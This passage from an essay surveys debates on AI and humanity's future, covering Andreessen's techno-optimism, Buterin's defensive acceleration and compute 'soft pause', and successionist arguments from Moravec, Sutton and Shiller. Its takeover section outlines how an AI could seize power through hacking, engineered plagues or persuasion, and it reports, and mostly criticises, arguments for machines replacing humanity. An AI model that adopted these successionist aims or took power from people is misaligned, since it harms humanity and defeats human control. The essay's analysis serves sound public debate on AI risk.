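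Noah Smith, an economics blogger, shares Andreessen's values but takes the danger of extinction from AI seriously. He endorsed the manifesto when it appeared, and explained in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* that he wanted this kind of enthusiasm after the gloomy 2010s. But in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) compared the leading AI companies to a salesman whose microwave oven cooks food perfectly, paralyses its owners and has a 2 to 25 per cent chance of destroying the human race. He could think of only two reasons to build such a thing. The builders might believe that someone else will do it anyway, or that it will make them immortal if it doesn't kill them.

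### The patron saints

Andreessen ends the manifesto with a list of 56 "patron saints of techno-optimism", and promises that anyone who reads their work will become a techno-optimist. Many of them are economists who judged an economy by what it did for people, including Adam Smith, Milton Friedman and Simon. But the first two entries are the accounts of Verdon and Bayeslord, who disclaim any particular allegiance to biology in their notes. The list also includes Nick Land, whom Andreessen credits with the idea of the "techno-capital machine", in which markets and technology form a single process that feeds on its own results. Andreessen writes, "The techno-capital machine works for us. All the machines work for us", but Land did not expect the process to keep serving people.

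The charitable explanation is that Andreessen borrowed the vocabulary without the philosophy. Business people often do the same with Joseph Schumpeter, another of the saints on the list. They use his phrase "creative destruction" but seldom mention that he thought capitalism would not survive. The list is also too mixed to be a statement of doctrine. It includes John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel, and Bertrand Russell, who in 1955 joined Albert Einstein in warning that nuclear weapons might end the human race.

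Andreessen also alters what he borrows. One passage paraphrases the 1909 Futurist manifesto by Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, an Italian poet who later supported Mussolini. Andreessen replaces poetry with technology, which must assault the forces of the unknown and "force them to bow before man", so even at his most warlike he keeps humans in command. He also changes the role of natural selection. In the e/acc founders' version, people can lose the contest, but Andreessen says that markets make selection "work for us in the realm of ideas", so bad ideas die while the people who had them survive and can think of others.

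Andreessen's critics can reply that he borrowed more than vocabulary. He wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity", and he writes that societies, like sharks, "grow or die". Verdon told Lex Fridman almost exactly the same thing two months later. A process that must never slow down is hard to reconcile with the claim that it serves people, because people must be able to stop something that serves them. Andreessen also concedes that machines increasingly make decisions for people. He thinks the freedom that comes with wealth more than makes up for this, yet a few pages earlier he insists that people will always be the masters of technology. He never says whether the machine's growth or human good should take priority if the two conflict.

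The charitable reading seems right about what Andreessen wants, but the critical reading is right that he has left something out. His heroes contradict one another only in a future where machines no longer need people. He doesn't believe in that future, so he has never had to choose between Simon and Land. The list is weak evidence that he secretly agrees with Land, and more likely means that he hasn't thought the question worth settling.

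### Thiel's hesitation

In June 2025, Ross Douthat interviewed Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an influential investor, for The New York Times. *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025) reproduces their exchange about human survival. After asking about people in AI who hope for a successor species or a merger of mind and machine, Douthat suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh". When Douthat remarked that he was hesitating, Thiel replied, "Well, I don't know", and protested that the question contained many others. Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel answered "Yes", adding that he would also like people to "radically solve these problems".

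The main problem Thiel had in mind was death. Transhumanists want to transform people radically by giving them immortal bodies, and Thiel wants a transformation that goes beyond the body. The Colson Center, a Christian organisation that regards transhumanism as a heresy, quotes him as saying that people should be able to "change your heart and change your mind and change your whole body". He considered gender transition too modest a change.

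To Heer, the hesitation suggested that Thiel and other billionaires are sick of the human species and want to escape from it. A sympathetic article, WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, assumed that Thiel wants humanity to survive. It attributed his hesitation to a fear that people who dread catastrophe will surrender their freedom to anyone who promises safety.

Thiel's pause in a live interview is weak evidence for either reading. Douthat's question was ambiguous, since it came straight after one about successors and mergers, and immortal bodies might save living people without preserving the species. Thiel's remarks about transformation are better evidence. They suggest that he cares most about living people escaping death, and Heer notes that he has long promoted cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. This priority would make him a transhumanist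 rather than a successionist.

Thiel only partly belongs among the market techno-optimists. Like them, he wants faster technology and less regulation. But Andreessen describes a centuries-long upward spiral, whereas Thiel believes that progress largely stalled around 1970, and he blames the hippies. He told Douthat that he debated this with Andreessen in 2013 and that Andreessen, who disagreed at first, has since moved some way towards his view. They also differ about human nature. Andreessen says he accepts the economist Thomas Sowell's "Constrained Vision", which means "taking people as they are", while Thiel would like to change nearly everything about them.

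Thiel's reasons are also religious. According to Fortune (2026), he has spent about a year developing a theory of the Antichrist, in private lectures in San Francisco and Rome and in two essays for the Catholic journal First Things. He told Douthat that a modern Antichrist would resemble the climate activist Greta Thunberg more than a mad scientist, because such a ruler would come to power by offering protection from technology. Andreessen has a similar fear, of a world government policing every computer, but he expects markets to deliver the good future. Thiel also hopes for eternal life, which Christianity has long promised.

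### Andreessen and his firm in 2026

In January 2026 the firm, which opposes a pause in AI development, reissued a conversation about the manifesto between its two founders (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). It also reissued The a16z Show's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), with a summary that calls fears of existential catastrophe misplaced. The firm was evidently willing to apply arguments from ChatGPT's first year to much more capable systems.

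Andreessen talked about work rather than survival on Joe Rogan's podcast later that year. According to Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*, he praised AI workers for never getting drunk or sick and never complaining to human resources. He also said AI would give human workers a "universal basic superpower". He had predicted a jobs boom the month before.

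The economic argument for that prediction comes from the manifesto, where he relies on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. Andreessen infers that people will always find work, however good the machines become. But the principle guarantees only that some trade will be worthwhile, not that the wage will buy food. If a machine can do a person's daily work in one minute, and running it costs $14.40 a day, nobody will pay that person more than a cent a day. Wages hold up only while machine time is scarce and expensive, and Andreessen wants intelligence to become "too cheap to meter". He could reply, as he does in the a16z essay, that prices would fall almost to zero too. That might be true of software and furniture, but people need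 land to grow food, and land doesn't become more plentiful when machines do.

On Rogan's programme, Andreessen also described the programmer of the future as someone "overseeing an org chart of bots" that number in the thousands. This is the 2026 form of the tool premise, with a person still at the top. If a thousand bots each made one decision a minute, they would make nearly 17 decisions a second, too many for him to check. He could set their instructions and sample the results, but otherwise he would have to trust that they weren't pursuing goals he hadn't given them.

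## Defensive accelerationists and human control as a condition on progress

Vitalik Buterin makes human control a condition that new technology has to meet, because he thinks people could lose command of their machines, whereas Andreessen assumes they will keep it. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed with Andreessen that technology could make the future vastly better than the present, but disagreed with him about which technologies to develop. Buterin thinks some kinds improve the world much more reliably than others, and that people pursuing profit will not single them out.

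Much of Buterin's case for technology matches the manifesto's. He points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, where the overall rise is far larger than the dips from the two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward. He thinks even a ten-year delay would do enormous harm, and he criticizes American regulators for approving drugs too slowly. But he explains past progress differently. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led companies and governments to pay for research. Buterin argues that these successes came from deliberate human effort, not from a "techno-capital machine."

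Buterin treats superintelligence as an exception because he sees AI as a new kind of mind that could become the planet's dominant species, whereas the printing press and the aeroplane only changed which humans had power. He compares its arrival to humans surpassing monkeys. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would leave islands of civilization that could rebuild, but a superintelligence that turned against people "may well leave no survivors", even on Mars. It would not need to hate anyone, because people might just be in the way of its goals. Buterin admits that this argument is speculative and has several steps, but notes that it has held up through more than ten years of criticism. He doesn't think the outcome has to be probable for the argument to matter, because everyone's life is at stake.

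### Why humans, and why in control

Buterin wants people to spread to the planets and stars because he believes "humanity is deeply good". When others point to war, colonialism and the mistreatment of animals, he asks, "compared to what?" People, unlike cats, sometimes give up meat on principle. In about a billion years the Sun will make the Earth too hot for life, and if any earthly life outlasts that, it will be because humans moved it or shielded it. He concludes that humans are "the brightest star", the only known beings who try to care about what is good.

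On this argument, people have a value that doesn't depend on how much they produce or how many ideas they have, which is more than Verdon or Andreessen offers them. But it doesn't defend *Homo sapiens* as such, because if humans matter for trying to be good, a machine that tried harder would matter more, and people would be in the position of the cat. The scientist Michael Nielsen came close to saying this in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), two days after Buterin's essay appeared. He praised the essay's conclusion as "a terrific vision" but thought it undervalued the many possible posthumanities, "which may make a brighter star".

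Buterin could accept this, since he claims only that humans are the brightest star anyone has seen so far. His premise still justifies refusing to risk humanity for a possibly better successor. Nobody has yet seen a machine with a long record of moral effort, and if machines replaced humans and turned out to be indifferent to the good, the only known beings who care about it would be gone.

Beyond survival, Buterin wants a future in which people "retain meaningful agency over the world" and are not the pets of superior machines. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in 2024, wasn't sure that powerlessness would be so bad. He had enjoyed being a child, when his parents ran everything and he understood little of what they did. Buterin replied that many people would rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep, and gave the example of people who keep working after making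 ten million dollars. Wiblin suspected that such people are mainly overrepresented in the news. Buterin conceded that the preference varies a lot from person to person.

His example of an entrepreneur who won't retire doesn't show that many people want a say in the fate of the universe. Such an entrepreneur wants a challenge and some chance of success, and people can have both without power over anyone's future, as mountaineers do.

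Buterin's better argument is about safety. He argues that people without power survive only as long as the powerful want them to, whether the powerful are machines or human rulers. He quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", to explain why even despots could never watch everybody, but AI could let a ruler do so. Robot armies would replace soldiers who might refuse an order, and Buterin credits people in that position with preventing nuclear wars and allowing the Berlin Wall to open. A dictatorship with both tools might last forever. His condition therefore requires control to be spread among many humans, and one person commanding a billion obedient machines would not meet it.

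Vitalik Buterin's Twitter followers seem to share his concern about one group controlling advanced AI. He ran nine polls asking whether people would rather have one group monopolize it with a ten-year lead or have everyone wait ten years, and the majority chose to wait in all nine. Nielsen pointed out that followers of a decentralized currency's co-founder are not a typical sample.

Nielsen also doubts that ordinary people have much agency to lose, because large organisations already direct most of what people do and technology gives control to those who make the tools. This is true even of open-source software, which anyone may change but few people can. If he is right, Buterin's condition is more demanding, because people would have to create agency as well as preserve it. The danger would be no smaller, since a permanent dictatorship could still take away people's freedom to resign from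 a large organisation, vote or emigrate.

### From a value to a rule

If humans are worth keeping and should stay in control, the dangers to avoid are extinction and permanent domination by machines or by a few people. Buterin thinks making defence easier reduces both dangers, because fewer people die when attacking is difficult, and people who can protect themselves have less need of a protector who might never give up power. He contrasts Switzerland, whose mountains have helped it stay free and highly decentralized among stronger neighbours, with the open Eurasian steppe, where peoples had little to hide behind and either conquered or were conquered.

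Technology can give people some of the protection that mountains do. Buterin's rule is therefore to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack them, as long as they don't give a central authority more power. Effective altruists already had a similar principle called differential technology development, but he says d/acc puts more weight on liberal and democratic values.

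In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin defended the rule by considering what would happen without each of its parts. Without the preference for defence, everyone has powerful technology and no protection from it, so eventually someone offers protection and stays in charge. Without decentralization, the authority meant to keep people safe can itself endanger them. He cites a hypothetical scheme in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" that uploads video and sound for machines to check. Without acceleration, whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

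Vaccines pass this test easily. Buterin described to 80,000 Hours an imaginary plague that kills 45 per cent of its victims and in which each patient infects 18 others. He thought that air filters and ultraviolet lamps in buildings might halve the number of infections, to 9. An outbreak shrinks only when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If a patient would otherwise infect R people, the share of the population that must be immune is

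1 − 1/R

which is 94 per cent when R is 18 and 89 per cent when R is 9. Filters alone therefore hardly reduce the number of people who need a vaccine, although they slow the disease while laboratories make one.

Adding simple precautions makes a much bigger difference. In Buterin's sketch of a milder pandemic in 2042, 60 per cent of people put on a mask when a pocket detector finds the virus and stay at home if they test positive. If these precautions worked perfectly for those who took them, they would cut the 9 infections to 3.6, and the outbreak would end once 72 per cent of the remaining people were immune. Several measures together might stop the plague without a government forcing anyone to comply, though no single measure would.

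A vaccine protects the person who takes it and is very hard to use against anyone else. If the recipe is public and local clinics can make the doses, no company or state can withhold them. Balvi, a fund that Buterin helped set up with a cryptocurrency windfall, pays for vaccine research only if it is open source.

Equipment for making vaccines is harder to classify as defensive than the vaccines themselves. Buterin hopes every village might have a "bio printer" to make its own doses, but a machine that can make any vaccine might also be able to make something dangerous. Nielsen expected this kind of difficulty, because most technologies have both peaceful and harmful uses and because countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive.

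Military technology is a doubtful case even by Buterin's own account. Weapons that make a coast hard to attack seem to fit his rule, and Ukraine, with almost no navy, used them to destroy about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet at low cost. But he warns that engineers who start work because of one war may find their products used in a very different one a year later. He also thinks enthusiasm for American weapons depends on trusting America to be both good and dominant for as long as the weapons exist. Even a purely defensive system can help an attacker. A country that could stop every incoming missile could fire its own without fear of retaliation, which is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

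Buterin replies that the idea of freedom also has unclear cases, and people don't abandon it for that reason. This is fair if most cases are clear, but AI, the technology he worries about most, is one of the unclear ones. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help its owner repair the flaw or exploit it.

Andreessen is pleased that inventors keep so little of the value they create, but Nielsen sees this as a problem for funding defensive technology. The makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the benefit, so companies have too little reason to prepare for the next pandemic. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if the vaccine makers had made ten times the profit, and he complains that Buterin never explained how to change the market.

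Buterin knows that advice alone achieves little. He told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something to Ethereum developers, he gets about a 10 per cent change in behaviour, and otherwise people redescribe what they were already doing as part of his vision. An AI company could likewise call its existing products defensive. In 2025 he proposed better ways of funding open projects that benefit everybody, as well as legal measures.

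### Brakes for a short timeline

In 2023 Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 10 per cent. By the 2024 interview he had lowered it to 8 or 9 per cent. He thought AI had improved less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before. He suggested that companies could not repeat the huge jump in spending that had produced the earlier gains, and that they might be taking more care. These were impressions of a single year, and they look dated given the warnings AI developers gave in 2026. Even 8 per cent is a very large risk. If the outcome were extinction, that would mean an expected 640 million deaths among the 8 billion people now alive.

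Buterin's critics in AI safety objected that installing air filters everywhere and rewriting the world's software would take decades, while they expected superintelligence in about six years. He called this the most compelling argument against his first essay, which had given no plan for slowing anything down. He answered it in January 2025 by asking what regulation he would support if the risk was high and time was short.

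Buterin's preferred answer was liability, which means making people pay for the harm their AI causes. He would start with users, and include the companies that build or host a model because many users couldn't afford to pay for a catastrophe. He would also consider charging the owners of any equipment that an AI took over during an attack, which would give a laboratory with badly protected machines a financial reason to secure them. He wants developers to build "mecha suits for the human mind", which respond to a person's intentions, rather than new forms of self-sustaining life. Liability for users would favour this kind of AI, because users who had to pay for whatever their AI did would prefer systems they could control.

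Lawsuits have the same weakness as Andreessen's reliance on criminal law, since nobody can sue after human extinction. They might still prevent it if smaller accidents came first and owners learned from the cost. Buterin points out a bigger gap, which is that governments usually exempt armed forces from safety rules, even though he thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a real disaster.

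For that reason he described a stronger measure, which he calls a soft pause, to use only if liability seemed insufficient. Governments would prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running, and the permission would cover every such chip or none. Phones and home computers would be exempt. He thinks a year of emergency work could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

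This is a large concession from Buterin, who distrusts central power, because a few institutions could turn off most of the world's AI. But they could not turn it off only for their rivals, and the power to stop everyone's machines is much less dangerous than the power to use them. Cheating would be a more serious problem. If a pause left only a hundredth of the world's computing power running, and one government had secretly kept another hundredth, that government would have half of what still worked. Buterin proposes inspections to prevent this, and says both measures are stopgaps because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

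Buterin expressed the same values in 2026. In February, when someone suggested that he work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), he replied on X that what mattered was "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration", according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026). Later that month, he said the task was to steer exponential progress away from "undesirable attractors", by which he means futures that are easy to fall into and hard to leave (ForkLog, 2026). In a conversation in May, he discussed "sanctuary technology", which keeps people safe without taking away their freedom to act. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), a summary of that conversation, also mentions the risk of relying too much on automated systems and the growing importance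 of thinking for oneself.

By December Buterin was criticizing people who share his fear of extinction. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* describes his objections to Plan C, in which safety-minded labs would get ahead of less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. He argued that this would concentrate decisions about AI and make the labs distrust one another. He preferred to spread defensive capacity and widen access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

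That preference for open models is hard to reconcile with the soft pause. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, and some of those people may want to use it for attacks. A pause would still limit how many copies could run on large machines, so the two proposals don't fully contradict each other. But they protect against different dangers, and an open model that helps prevent a dictatorship could make a catastrophe more likely.

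### Who is being defended?

Not all supporters of d/acc share Buterin's belief in the special value of humans. In the d/acc research group's *Note about this project's genesis*, the project's founder values any information that reproduces itself, and sees a skull as equipment for copying DNA, much as clothes and houses are. Reproduction makes new kinds of things possible, and the founder considers novelty good in itself. This view implies that plants, animals and any other self-copying systems, biological or not, matter in the same way as people.

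The founder notices that this seems to conflict with Buterin's "brightest star", but thinks the two views agree in practice. People thrive when the ecosystems around them are diverse, so anyone who wants to defend humans has a reason to protect other species.

This works for forests, because people depend on them, but not for a self-copying program that competes with people for electricity. Buterin would want to stop such a program even if it produced many new things, whereas the founder's principle gives no clear reason to favor people over it. In this respect the founder is closer to Verdon, although Verdon measures success by persistence and energy and the founder by novelty.

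A preference for defence does not specify who should be defended. Encryption that keeps a dictator out of a citizen's computer would also keep people out of a computer that a hostile AI was using. Distributing power widely might mean giving some of it to machines. Buterin avoids these conclusions only because he adds that humans should keep their agency, and someone can adopt his preference for defence without that addition. He also mentions enthusiasts who call themselves d/acc but describe their focus as "OFFENSE".

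### Can defence hold against a superintelligence?

Many people who accept Buterin's values doubt that his method can protect them. A superintelligence might think a thousand times faster than its opponents and find weapons they had never imagined. Wiblin suggested that defenders may do well when machines attack machines, because programmers can repair a flaw in software as soon as they find it. But if an AI discovered a disease that the immune system could not fight, nobody could rewrite everyone's genes in time.

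Nielsen raises a related worry about what he calls "recipes for ruin", simple but undiscovered ways to destroy civilization. If any exist, he thinks the only sensible protection is never to find them. Faster research on defence might even uncover one by accident.

Defence also depends on rough equality between the attacker's AI and the defender's. Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours why he doubts that equality would last. If two AIs both grow exponentially at the same rate, the stronger one keeps the same proportional lead. But an AI that helps to improve itself may grow faster as it becomes more capable. Suppose its growth is proportional to the square of its ability x, with k as a constant. Then

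dx/dt = kx², so x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

where x₀ is its ability at the start. Let one AI begin at 1 and another at 1.1. When kt reaches 0.9, the first has grown to 10 and the second to 110. A lead of 10 per cent has become a lead of 11 to 1. No real system could follow this curve for long, because it reaches infinity in a finite time, but a short stretch of it might be enough to decide a conflict.

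Buterin begins his reply, in a 2025 essay, by listing three ways an AI could take over: hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. Intelligence doesn't remove every physical obstacle to these methods, since even a virus designed by a genius has to get past air filters.

The case for defence is strongest in software. Buterin expects AI to become so good at finding flaws that developers will remove them before releasing a program, and mathematicians can already prove that some programs have certain properties. A correct proof holds however clever the attacker is, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. In 2024, bug-free code still seemed very far away to him. Part of what he expected has since happened. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives the personal views of its author, describes a wave of disclosures that some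 people call "Black October", in which AI systems found critical flaws in the core infrastructure of the internet. It presents the disclosures as part of an urgent effort to make software safer. Until owners install the repairs, however, attackers can also use the published flaws.

Persuasion is the hardest route to block, since there is no proof that a person can't be fooled. A defender also has to block all three routes. If each defence independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, all three would hold only 73 per cent of the time.

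Buterin doesn't claim that these defences would hold forever. He wrote in 2023 that no group of humans "using tools with their hands" could match a superintelligence, and he hopes that people will eventually merge with AI, first through brain interfaces and later through uploading. Until then, defences could stop weaker systems and give people time. This is a good answer to the claim that defence is useless, because each improvement raises the level of ability an AI would need to win, and the first dangerous systems may not be far above that level. But it works poorly if one AI leaps far ahead of everything else, so the soft pause matters more to his position than its status as a last resort suggests.

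People might also lose control without any attack. *The Silent Consensus* describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate money better than any human competitor. If its managers only slow it down, they have a strong incentive to stop managing. Once enough companies do the same, people no longer run the economy. Buterin makes a similar argument, and Nielsen replies that humans still run chess even though computers are vastly better at it. But spectators want to watch humans play chess, while few customers care whether a human chose the route of their parcel. Defensive technology offers no protection here, because nobody has been hacked, infected or deceived. Buterin's advice to keep thinking for oneself may help individuals, but a manager who follows it could still lose the company to a rival who doesn't.

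## The case that AI should succeed humanity, and the replies

Buterin fears a future in which machines run everything and people have no say. Successionists expect much the same future and think people should welcome it. They make four main arguments: AIs are our descendants, nobody can prevent succession, machines could live better lives than people do, and humans were never as important as they believed.

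In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) compares letting AI succeed humanity to releasing an invasive species on an island. But Torres objects that the label "successionist" leaves out transhumanists, many of whom would also replace humanity.

### Machines as children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants. He drew on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's proposal that life began as clay crystals that copied their own patterns. Some crystals made organic molecules that helped them, and the molecules eventually became better at copying themselves than the clay. Moravec thought genes were now in the position of the clay. They had built brains, and brains had produced languages, tools and sciences that people pass on by teaching. In his view, this culture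 still needs human bodies to carry it, but it won't once machines can maintain and improve it alone. Moravec expected people to live off the machines' work for a while and then, like elderly parents, "silently fade away". He thought the loss would be small, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI-safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) quotes Moravec as calling such machines "ourselves in more potent form". Sutton, who won computing's Turing Award for work on how machines learn from rewards, makes the same comparison. Kulveit also quotes him as saying that parents guide their children without treating them as machines to control, and that "AI will be no different".

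People care about what comes after them, and much of their work would seem pointless if nobody followed. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that robots with a mix of human and non-human qualities could make our lives more meaningful by providing a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after we die. But this only works if the successors are enough like us to use what we leave. A cure for cancer, for example, is worth nothing to a being without a body. Replacing ordinary children with artificial offspring, rather than having both, would need a further argument.

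The comparison with children also works against succession. Parents accept that their children will outlive them, but children don't normally cause their parents' deaths. A daughter who kills her father to inherit his house is a murderer, even if she makes better use of the house. Moravec's image of fading away suggests a natural death, whereas Sutton has said that machines could displace humans from existence. Many people also have actual children, and Kulveit points out that most want those children to inherit the future.

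It is also unclear what an AI would inherit from humanity. Biological children get their parents' genes, and adopted children get years of care and a way of life. Today's language models inherit something from the vast amount of human writing they learn from, but Sutton thinks these models are a passing phase. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) predicted that future systems would learn from experience instead of human data. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess this way. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games, and within hours it had taught itself to beat one of the strongest chess programs in the world. If Sutton is right, the AIs he expects to succeed humanity will inherit less from it than today's language models do.

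Human babies are born with fears, affections and a need for company that make their experience much like their parents', while an AI starts with whatever its designers reward. This difference would weaken his argument if he answered that babies learn from experience too.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said it was "our choice" whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified because they are not us. But if seeing AIs as our offspring is a choice, it can't also be a reason to accept them, because making that choice wouldn't make being replaced by them any less serious.

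Patel replied that kinship wouldn't be enough anyway. The Nazis were human, but nobody who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be comfortable handing power to them. He thought people should try to make AIs honest and willing to refuse harmful requests, much as parents raise children to be decent without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel didn't think so, but he saw no reason for parents to stop teaching their own values.

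### From inevitable to good

Sutton's other main argument is that succession will happen whatever people think of it. He set out four steps for Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will go on to superintelligence.
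4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to AI or to humans augmented by AI. He has allowed for the second possibility since at least 2022, when he described the goal as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" more intelligent beings, according to Amii, the Alberta institute he advises.

The steps about research are plausible, at least if "eventually" can mean a long time. The opening step is meant to rule out a collective decision to stop, but people can agree on one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Rival governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, and in 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army relied on them. Superintelligence would be harder to give up because its potential benefits are so much greater, but only a few companies can build the largest systems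 today.

Sutton also campaigns against the kind of agreement he says won't happen. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* describes a speech in Edmonton in which he called instead for "decentralized cooperation" between people, or machines, with different goals. He could say that attempts at control would do harm even if they failed. That may be true, and it would be a reason to oppose control, but it wouldn't show that control is impossible.

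The weakest step in Sutton's argument is the one from intelligence to power. The cleverest people seldom rule, and the physicists who built the atomic bomb did not decide where it was dropped. A comparison between species would support Sutton better, since humans control the fate of chimpanzees, but chimpanzees didn't design humans to serve them. If people could build a superintelligence that did what its owners wanted, the owners would have the power, which is what Andreessen expects and Buterin fears.

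Sutton can still rely on the words "over time". Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody releases a powerful AI that has its own aims and that nobody can recall. The chance of this happening at least once in n years is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63 per cent over a century and more than 99 per cent over five centuries. Nearly any disaster becomes almost certain in this way if the yearly risk never falls. But people can change the yearly risk. If they cut it to a tenth of 1 per cent, the figure for a century drops to under 10 per cent, and most people care a great deal whether a disaster happens in their own lifetime or their grandchildren's.

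Even a correct forecast would not show that succession is good. Patel accepted all four steps and still wasn't reassured. He said that if he had lived in Russia in the 1900s and been told that the tsar was governing badly and the country needed change, he would have asked what kind of change before supporting it. Sutton agreed that succession could turn out well or badly, which is hard to reconcile with his claim, reported by NUS News, that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good".

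He therefore needs separate reasons for optimism, and he gave Patel several. One is that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so succeeding would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He also asked people to consider the universe's point of view. It has produced stars, then planets, then life, and is now producing designed beings. In his view, plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designed minds could be understood, which would allow them to change in new ways and at different speeds.

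This contrast between copying and design does not fit present AI very well. Engineers design the learning procedure, but a system's abilities come from training, and researchers often can't explain how they work. Sutton's best-known essay, "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), argues that systems that learn for themselves tend to beat systems built on researchers' own understanding. The list of cosmic stages has the same weakness as e/acc's appeal to physics. The stage after life on a planet may be the death of its star, so coming later doesn't make a stage better.

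Sutton is more persuasive when he says that change should be voluntary. But succession can't be both voluntary and inevitable, because it isn't inevitable if people can refuse it. He might mean that each person should be free to refuse augmentation while power gradually passes to those who accept it. In that case, people who refused would keep their bodies but lose their influence, which isn't the choice they thought they were making.

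### The charge of speciesism

Descent and inevitability are reasons to accept succession. The argument from greater value is that people ought to bring it about.

The best-known version of this case is a remark that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, made to Elon Musk at Musk's birthday celebration in 2015. According to Business Insider's *Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favoring human species* (2023), which relies on The New York Times, Page said that humans would eventually merge with machines and called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes Musk's reply, which began "Well, yes, I am pro-human".

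Musk has told the story several times since. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that Page wanted "a digital god" as soon as possible, Futurism reported. In April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the company existed because Page had called him a specieist, according to Fortune (2026). This account helped his case, and the defence lawyer told the jury that Musk had simply lost a power struggle. The story is therefore better evidence of their quarrel than of exactly what Page believes.

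The charge of speciesism comes from animal ethics. In the 1970s the philosopher Peter Singer popularized the term "speciesism" for giving less weight to a creature's suffering merely because of its species, which he compared to racism. If machines can suffer, his argument applies to them too. But Singer asks for equal consideration of equal interests, and opponents of racism don't conclude that one race should be replaced by another. Someone who rejected speciesism entirely would want both humans and conscious machines to flourish, and would need another reason to favor replacing humans.

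### Shiller's case for replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), tries to supply that reason. He assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that are like natural ones in every morally important way, including consciousness, and that leaving out human faults will be fairly easy. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, so people age, fall ill, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly. Designers could instead make creatures that are wise, loyal, good-humoured and permanently healthy.

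He also assumes the Future Beneficence Principle: if people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, they should do so, even if this changes who the future generations are.

The last condition deals with the non-identity problem. A climate policy affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two the people alive will be different from those who would otherwise have existed. Those who then suffer under a bad policy can't say that it made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Most people still think the policy is wrong. Shiller infers that duties to the future depend on how good the lives are, whoever lives them. If it is wrong to choose much worse lives for a small gain, he sees no good reason to deny that people should make a small sacrifice for much better ones.

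Shiller also argues that land, energy and raw materials are limited, and that human bodies need a lot of them. If an artificial life were twice as good as a human one and used a tenth of the resources, giving the same resources to machines would produce 20 times as much well-being. Shiller concludes that once such machines are possible, people should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and use the resources to create and sustain the machines.

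Shiller wants this to happen gently, with nobody killed or forbidden to have children. Each generation would be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He says this would be the good and decent thing to do, without claiming that people have a strict duty to do it.

Shiller also answers three objections. Some people think struggle gives life depth, so perfect creatures would have shallow lives. He replies that designers could give them obstacles too, and that evolution is unlikely to have hit on the ideal amount of misery. Nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that they will later appreciate being solvent. Others would rather improve humans than replace them, but he expects building new minds to be easier than improving existing ones, and improved humans would still need food and space. Finally, people might value humanity for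 adding to the world's diversity, but he answers that artificial creatures could be far more varied, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

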